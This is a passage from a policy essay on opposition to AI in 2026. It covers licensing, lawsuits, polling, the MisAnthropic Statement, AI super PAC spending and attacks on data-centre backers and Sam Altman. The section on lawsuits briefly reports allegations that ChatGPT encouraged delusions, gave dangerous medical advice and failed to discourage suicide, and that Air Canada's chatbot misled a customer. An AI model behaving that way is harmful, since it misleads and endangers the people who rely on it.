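None of these laws covers the hobbyist. The public consortium, which people who distrust companies might well prefer, has the same duties under European law as the giant company.

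### Licences and pauses

A licence stops anyone from releasing a system before officials approve it. OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS, but the political mood has changed a great deal since. None of the three state laws requires such approval. California's SB 1047 would have gone further than those laws by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely and by placing duties on the operators of large computing centres. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly on the grounds that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. No later bill that CSIS examined includes the shutdown requirement.

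The federal government has come closer to licensing in practice than any state, although it officially opposes heavy regulation. In June 2026 an executive order set up voluntary government testing of models before release. On 12 June the government used export controls to block people who aren't US citizens from two of Anthropic's models. By August the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Unpublished criteria can't do much to reassure people who fear the technology, because outsiders can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or for political reasons. They may also lead people to suspect that well-connected companies get better treatment.

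A pause is less targeted, because it stops a developer's work however well the developer behaves. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence is one example, and moratoria on building data centres are another. Existing systems would keep running. If a country stopped the training of new models for two years, a singer whose recordings were used to train an existing model would still be unpaid, and that model's owner would face no new competitors during that time.

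### Suing under ordinary law

A conduct objection doesn't always require a new law. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

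The charge of presenting an unsafe product as safe is about conduct, because an honest company could have warned people. Some of the other allegations, though made against one company, could produce something close to a rule about a technology. If a court decided that a program which imitates a close friend is too dangerous for children by design, other companies selling such programs, including careful ones, would have to take the ruling into account. It is too early to know whether any judge will rule this way.

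Luccioni and LaCroix would rely heavily on existing law. They argue that AI companies are, or should be, subject to the ordinary rules on negligence, consumer protection, competition, copyright and deceptive practices. This approach has had some successes. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to the largest known copyright settlement. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Luccioni and LaCroix concede that such cases are isolated and limited to a few jurisdictions.

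Lawsuits also come after the harm, and they need a defendant. Mock jurors who learned they couldn't blame the AI sometimes shifted more of the blame to the victim, so a parent can't count on a jury to hold the company responsible. When the chatbot is an open-weight model that a stranger runs at home, there is nobody with money to sue.

Some proposals would give up part of this remedy in return for safety standards. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that government-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certification protect those developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. People who fear misuse might accept this trade if the standards were strict, but people who distrust the companies would lose one of their strongest tools. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national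 security, federal officials have also considered a self-regulatory organisation for AI, an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under government supervision. Critics fear that the industry would capture it, though a body with real power to punish would still do more than a published plan.

### Laws that answer the wrong complaint

Suppose lawmakers wrongly conclude that people are angry at AI companies rather than at the technology. They pass strict liability rules, and auditors find that every large developer is behaving well. Parents who think no child should confide in a machine that imitates a friend are still unhappy. The big companies may have made their chatbots duller for teenagers, but a 14-year-old can find an open-weight companion on a small website, or a well-meaning youth charity can offer one. The legislature acknowledged a version of this problem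 in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

Cheap models make this harder. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and put its cost at about $6 million, although the research behind it seems to have cost far more. CSIS thinks a bill in Michigan set its lower threshold at $5 million to catch models like R1. The bill would apply to the developer, which may be abroad, but not to the thousands of people who run copies. A ban on companion chatbots for children would at least apply to the website and the charity, but hardly any law could stop a teenager from running one on his own computer.

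The opposite mistake, regulating the technology when people are angry at companies, harms bystanders. Suppose people are furious with insurers who use software to refuse claims, and the legislature responds by requiring licences for all AI in medicine. The insurers have compliance departments, so they get their licences and go on refusing claims. A rural hospital that uses a small program to look for breast cancer in scans gives it up because nobody there has time for the paperwork, and some patients may get a later diagnosis.

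Fixed costs make such rules harder on small developers. If a licence costs $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Luccioni and LaCroix worry for this reason that such rules may keep smaller competitors out. If they are right, people who wanted to punish the big companies would end up helping those companies. A revenue threshold avoids this problem, and SB 53's findings mention the wish not to burden smaller firms. But the threshold also exempts anything dangerous that small developers build.

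Luccioni and LaCroix go further, claiming that policy meant to govern "AI" must fail because the word is too vague. They cite Canada, where a general AI bill collapsed after legal scholars complained that it left "high impact systems" undefined. That criticism of the bill is fair, but the laws that have passed regulate specific uses or models. Colorado regulates software that influences certain decisions, and California regulates models above a certain size. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves praise two measures that restrict a technology regardless of who owns it. One is a British law aimed at AI models that generate sexual images of children, and the other is the 1987 Montréal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments amended as the science advanced.

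A law aimed at particular companies is mostly wasted effort if the public's complaint is about the technology, because everyone else can keep developing and using it. But a broad law on the technology can harm hospitals and start-ups that nobody was complaining about. That risk is a reason to begin with companies, as many legislatures have, but it assumes that the dangers of AI can wait. Someone who thinks the next generation of systems could escape human control will reply that a weak law wastes the only time available to prevent it.

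### What the public backs

Large majorities of Americans support more regulation of AI. In October 2026, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans, according to Agsten and Bruine de Bruin. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more regulation that same month, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less.

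Opinion on the pace of development supports the same conclusion. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in the AP-NORC poll held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. When a Quinnipiac University poll offered four options for what US companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". In total, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop.

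In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Politicians often cite the desire for "guardrails", which 91% called important, but supporting guardrails doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. The question about standards is better because it mentions a tradeoff, though not one that would cost respondents money. No state has passed a law requiring companies to meet independent standards, since California, New York and Illinois let each company write its own plan.

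People are also fairly clear about who should regulate AI. Navigator Research asked them which three bodies they would trust most to do it. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation had 21% each, and 17% trusted none of those listed. Illinois's auditors are the closest equivalent in current law to the independent experts, but AI companies hire them.

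The support is broad but not very strong. In Navigator's polling, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living, though AI's share had tripled since December 2025. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties want the government to make promoting innovation a high priority. A strict licensing system might lose some of its supporters if it kept a useful product from them.

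### Whether the objection affects the support

Many people who like AI or use it often also want it regulated more. Navigator Research found majorities for more regulation among frequent users (62%) and among people who say they love the technology (57%). In the USC survey, 73% of daily users said the government was doing too little, compared with 76% of people who don't use AI. People who love AI are unlikely to object to the technology itself. They may be worried about what companies do with it, or about a few dangerous uses and users.

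Distrust of the companies doesn't account for all of the support for independent standards either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% of adults had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies and 86% wanted independent standards, so at least 10% must have held both views. That is at least two in five of those who trust the leaders, and the real share is probably higher.

Two studies disagree about how much distrust affects support for regulating AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call it "one key predictor", but they report how common distrust is, not how closely it is linked to support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation and found no link between their answers and their trust in technology firms. Support was also unrelated to political ideology or trust in government, but it was higher among people who knew more about AI.

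Both could be right, because the questions differ. Saying that AI requires regulation is a general judgement, while saying that the government does "too little" also expresses dissatisfaction with the current government. A person who distrusts big business may be more likely to say the latter. Lundgren and Tallberg's test pooled all seven countries, so a link that exists only in the United States could have disappeared in the average. Their test is still the stronger evidence, since it held other attitudes constant.

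Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with a university education, a high income and a professional or managerial job cared less than others about putting safety before innovation, and more about having governments rather than technology firms make the rules. Most legislators and their advisers belong to this group, so they may hear the public's worry about safety as a complaint about who is in charge, the issue they feel more strongly about.

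People seem to back almost any rule that a pollster describes. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, even the less popular designs, such as rules that technology firms write for themselves, scored above the midpoint between opposition and support. A politician who finds that 70% or 80% of voters like a bill therefore learns little about why.

Hardly any published poll compares people's objections to AI with the remedies they would choose. In one poll, 30% told Quinnipiac that they would stop development, and in a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, 27% thought creating AI was wrong whatever the benefits. The shares are similar, but they needn't represent the same people. Someone who wants a halt until experts can evaluate a system's safety expects that the system might one day pass, so they may not think creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits.

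## How the distinction is used to credit or discredit opponents of AI

Politicians seldom learn why voters support a rule, so they often judge a demand by who makes it. Both sides of the AI debate therefore put a lot of effort into attacking each other's honesty, motives and funders.

A movement can be legitimate and still be wrong about AI. What matters is how its members argue and organise, and five tests cover most of the accusations in this debate:

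- Its members give reasons that others can weigh. "This will raise my electricity bill" qualifies, and so does "no child should confide in a machine", because a neighbour can argue with either. A threat doesn't.
- Their claims are honest. Everyone makes mistakes, so the question is whether they correct them.
- The people they speak for exist and agree with them.
- Outsiders can find out who pays.
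- They use lawful means. Peaceful protesters who break a law openly and accept arrest are a borderline case.

A movement can pass all five tests whether its members object to a company or to a technology, and the same tests apply to the industry's campaigns. Neither side has always been honest. Opponents of data centres spread the mistaken 267% figure for electricity bills, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum blamed outsiders for the opposition to data centres on little evidence.

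### Luddites and doomers

People who call a critic of AI a Luddite usually mean that the critic irrationally fears machines. The word is unfair even to the original Luddites, some of whom spared the machines of masters who paid properly, and it suits few of today's critics, many of whom use AI themselves. Among Americans earning under $50,000 a year, 56% fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on, according to IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026). The law professor Nathaniel Persily thinks they are judging AI by the past 20 years of technology. If so, they may be wrong, but they are reasoning from experience, which is not irrational.

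The word makes even less sense for people who build AI. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan were among more than 1,000 AI workers who backed an international effort to find ways of slowing the most advanced development. Their support doesn't prove them right, and a slowdown that bound everyone could benefit a company that is already ahead, but nobody can plausibly say these workers don't understand the technology.

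The charge of fearing technology is stronger against the minority who would prohibit AI whatever its benefits, since new evidence of benefits can't change their minds. But people hold absolute views on other subjects too. Many would forbid the sale of kidneys however many lives it saved, and few would attribute that view to a fear of surgery.

"Doomer" is a label for people who forecast that AI may wipe out humanity, and the proper reply to a forecast is evidence about how likely it is. The industry's defenders also apply the word loosely, to hostility that seems to be mostly about jobs, bills and children. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself told investors, in the prospectus for its share sale in November 2026, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political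 backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned them that its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

### Neighbours and partisans

People who describe opposition to a data centre as "not in my back yard" are accusing residents of selfishly wanting the benefits of AI while somebody else lives beside the building. This is true of some people, since polling has found more support for data centres nationally than in people's own communities. But about a third of Americans opposed data centres nationally too, and they can't be asking for the building to go elsewhere.

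Self-interest doesn't disqualify anybody. The company that wants to build also has an interest, and the people who would live with the noise have the best reason to ask about it.

The labels "Luddite" and "NIMBY" also contradict each other, so a lobbyist who uses both for the same residents must be wrong about one. A Luddite opposes the technology itself, while a NIMBY objects only to having it built nearby. The difference matters in practice because a better site would satisfy only the NIMBY.

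Critics of the companies are more likely to be called anti-business, as ITIF called Blue Rose Research's populist scripts. Often the underlying accusation is partisanship, and some campaigners invite it. Shaunna Thomas runs Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers that favours regulation. She told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that Republican leaders and the Trump administration disagreed with most Americans about AI, and that Democrats should step into that space "boldly". Some Democrats object to the group because it also opposes certain Democrats, which they fear could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate.

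Other donors in Curi's account give to candidates of both parties. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so the charge of partisanship applies much more to some organisations than to voters.

### Which objection gets a hearing

The industry's defenders thus have a dismissive word for objections to the companies and for objections to the technology, but institutions respond more readily to complaints about companies' conduct. To act, a court needs a defendant who did something wrong, and a zoning board needs a nuisance. A company can also answer a complaint about its conduct by paying compensation or adding a safeguard and still keep its product, whereas people who object to the technology want it to give up the product.

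It is reasonable to treat objections to AI companies differently from objections to the technology. A rule against deceiving customers takes away nothing a company had a right to, while a ban on chatbots would take them away from a billion people, many of whom chose them and would miss them. It is also hard to bargain with someone who would not accept any terms. These are good reasons to demand more evidence and more public support before passing a ban, but they don't justify ignoring the people who ask for one.

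Democracies do restrict technologies outright, even when no owner has misbehaved. Many countries forbid anyone to clone human beings. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against switching on a nuclear power station that publicly owned utilities had already built at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power. The voters may have chosen badly, since the utilities later built a station nearby that burned coal and gas. But they had as much right to refuse the technology as to punish a careless operator.

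An objection to a company's conduct isn't always more reasonable than an objection to the technology. Someone who wants to ban Grok because he can't stand Elon Musk gives other people fewer reasons to consider than a parent who can explain why all companion chatbots should be kept from children.

### A complaint about conduct from people who fear the technology

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

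The organiser was the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, it made three specific charges:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its promises to pause on its own.
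- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

All three are about conduct, though many of the signatories also fear the technology under any owner. They include Joep Meindertsma and Holly Elmore of PauseAI and Nate Soares, whose institute warns that superintelligence would kill everyone. But Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed. Other signatories include the Authors Guild's chief executive, a campaigner for children's safety online, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and several winners of the Nobel prize and the Fields Medal. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the centre, said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

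They could agree because a complaint about hypocrisy doesn't depend on one's view of AI. The statement also objects to lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which Verdon can read as a complaint about too much regulation and Meindertsma as a complaint about too little. If Anthropic stopped advertising its safety record, Verdon might be satisfied, but Meindertsma wouldn't be, because the company would still be building AI.

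On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters. Their demand, a ban on self-improving AI, was an objection to the technology. One protester was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) also quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

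Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others would compete on safety. Amodei has argued that not building the technology would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. At the listing he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said the company would not give in to business or political pressure.

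That promise is close to the one the campaigners accuse Anthropic of dropping, except that the company alone decides when it is confident. NPR reported that a trust appoints four of the seven directors to protect the company's mission, but that the founders and a majority of voting shareholders could together dissolve the trust. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita pointed out that a costly safety decision would now also move the share price.

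The campaigners do well on most of the five tests. Anyone can check whether the company changed its policy, and more than 1,000 people signed. They were less open about who was behind the statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced that it had "joined a rare coalition", and the statement's website shows the centre's role only through its email addresses. Six days later, the centre's newsletter acknowledged that the centre had led the effort (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #86*, 2026). Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. His interest doesn't make the charges false, but readers ought to know about it.

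A less obvious drawback of the statement is that it might encourage Anthropic's rivals to promise less. They can't break a promise to pause if they never made one, and the statement condemns only Anthropic, the company that talks most about safety, even though it says the rivals are running the same race.

### Who pays

Opponents of AI often hear that their movement is "astroturf", a campaign that outsiders pay for and pass off as grassroots. Accusers have previously named wealthy effective altruists and China as the funders. A movement with outside funding isn't fake unless it hides its donors or invents its supporters. The November 2026 midterm elections are a good place to apply that standard to both sides, because US law requires political committees to report their spending.

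Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two networks, each with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

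| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Notable backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through a related nonprofit, and Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Alex Bores's primary in New York | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

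Bores, a state legislator, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million in primary spending by the two networks, including $21.3 million (42%) on his race. The side that wanted regulation spent nearly twice as much as the side that didn't, and Bores still lost. Voters didn't necessarily reject his views, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

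Money from AI therefore paid for both camps. Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit couldn't use its donation on elections, but the gift still makes it awkward to describe Public First as a movement of ordinary people against the industry. Curi reported a wider total of $48 million from AI safety groups and individual donors, which may partly overlap with Public First's spending. Many safety groups get money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has close ties to senior people at AI companies, especially Anthropic. Someone who distrusts all AI companies could reasonably wonder whether rules promoted with Anthropic's money would suit Anthropic best.

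One of the donors, Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gives to candidates of both parties, told Curi that he got involved because he feared industry money would frighten politicians into silence. On that view, safety money counters the industry's influence, and voters are better off hearing from two rich camps than from one.

The most serious accusation of secrecy is against the industry's network, Leading the Future. It sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and the network didn't respond to Sledge's request for comment. But shell companies hide who is paying, which is what people mean by astroturf.

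The industry's support became a liability in some races. In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the campaign finance watchdog Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much people despised the data centres and the AI that "no one asked for". Republicans did badly almost everywhere in the election, so AI can't explain all the defeats, but Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman withheld a second $25 million donation, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

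Opponents of data centres won nearly all the local measures on the same day as these defeats. Those wins are much better evidence of real support than a list of signatures or a well-funded committee, because a town's vote is harder to buy than an advertisement. The charge of astroturfing is therefore weakest against the residents, the opponents Burgum aimed it at.

### Violence, and who has to answer for it

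The five tests do not account for two attacks in April 2026. Someone fired 13 rounds at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". Police gave no details of a suspect or motive, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A few days later, on 10 April, someone attacked Altman's home with a firebomb. Prosecutors charged the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

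Two days later, police arrested two people over gunfire near the same house. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) treated this as a second attack on Altman, but OpenAI called it unrelated, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In Europe the targets have been buildings. Luccioni and LaCroix mention activists who threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam.

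The organisations that warn most loudly about AI condemned the attack on Altman at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI and Stop AI both said Moreno-Gama had never been a member, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said he had joined the group's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous.

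Stop AI faced harder questions, because police had earlier received calls that a co-founder named Kirchner was threatening to kill OpenAI employees. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, according to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026). The group said it had removed the co-founders who made provocative statements about violence in 2025, according to Political Bytes' *Tensions over AI reach new high after violent attacks* (2026).

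Some commentators nevertheless held peaceful critics responsible. The NonZero Newsletter reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Online commentators described the suspect as a PauseAI activist. Garry's List's *From AI doomerism to Molotov cocktail* went further and blamed politicians and publications that had treated extinction as a serious topic, arguing that they gave the fringe a credibility it couldn't earn alone.

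Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* gives the most developed version of the argument. It argues that if acts are judged by their consequences, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, and extinction is the largest harm there is. Once petitions fail, this logic points towards violence. The article credits the movement's leaders with condemning the attacks but criticizes them for never explaining why the logic doesn't lead there.

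The argument overlooks that people who judge acts by their consequences also have to ask whether violence works, and Platformer was surely right to call these attacks completely ineffectual. A firebomb doesn't stop a company from training its next model, and it discredits everyone who is asking for a pause. The argument would also count against anyone who warns of a large enough disaster, including climate scientists and the AI chief executives who have given some of the best-known warnings. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) opens with a film trailer in which prominent technology figures make the most alarming statements.

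Abrams makes the more modest claim that calmer language could reduce the risk of violence. That is plausible, but one attack is little evidence for it. Millions of people heard the warnings and did nothing violent, and the suspect's mental health has become an issue in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Warnings about extinction also can't easily explain the note at Gibson's home, which mentioned only data centres. If a warning is true, people should give it even though an unstable person may hear it, so its critics still have to show that it is false.

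Altman didn't use the attack in this way. In a blog post that day he asked people to tone down their rhetoric, but he called much of the criticism of the industry "quite valid" and wrote that he empathised with "anti-technology sentiments". He conceded more than most of his defenders did, and he treated opposition to the technology as a view a reasonable person might hold.

Journalists also tend to group peaceful acts with violent ones. Entrepreneur listed booed graduation speeches, firebombs and bullets in a single sentence as ways Americans were voicing displeasure. In July, activists protested against OpenAI's military work by laying body bags outside its headquarters, beside a banner naming children killed when an American bomb hit a school in Iran. The display threatened nobody, but Dellinger (2026), in *Body Bags Found Outside OpenAI HQ*, described it under a headline about executives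 who fear for their lives. In August, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, which Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, called "storming". The students may have broken the law, but a sit-in, unlike a shooting, gives other people something to argue with.

Companies need to make the same distinction. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists. After the attack on Altman, any AI company has good reason to watch for threats, but keeping records of lawful critics would give them a new complaint about its conduct.

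Pollsters have asked far more about trust in AI companies than about trust in the people who campaign against them, so the evidence on how the public sees these movements is indirect. The shooting in Indianapolis and the firebombing don't seem to have hurt the cause. Most of the rise in opposition to local data centres in Heatmap's polls came between February and May 2026, when both attacks happened. Perhaps most people never connected the violence with their neighbours' campaign, or did but cared more about the data centre.
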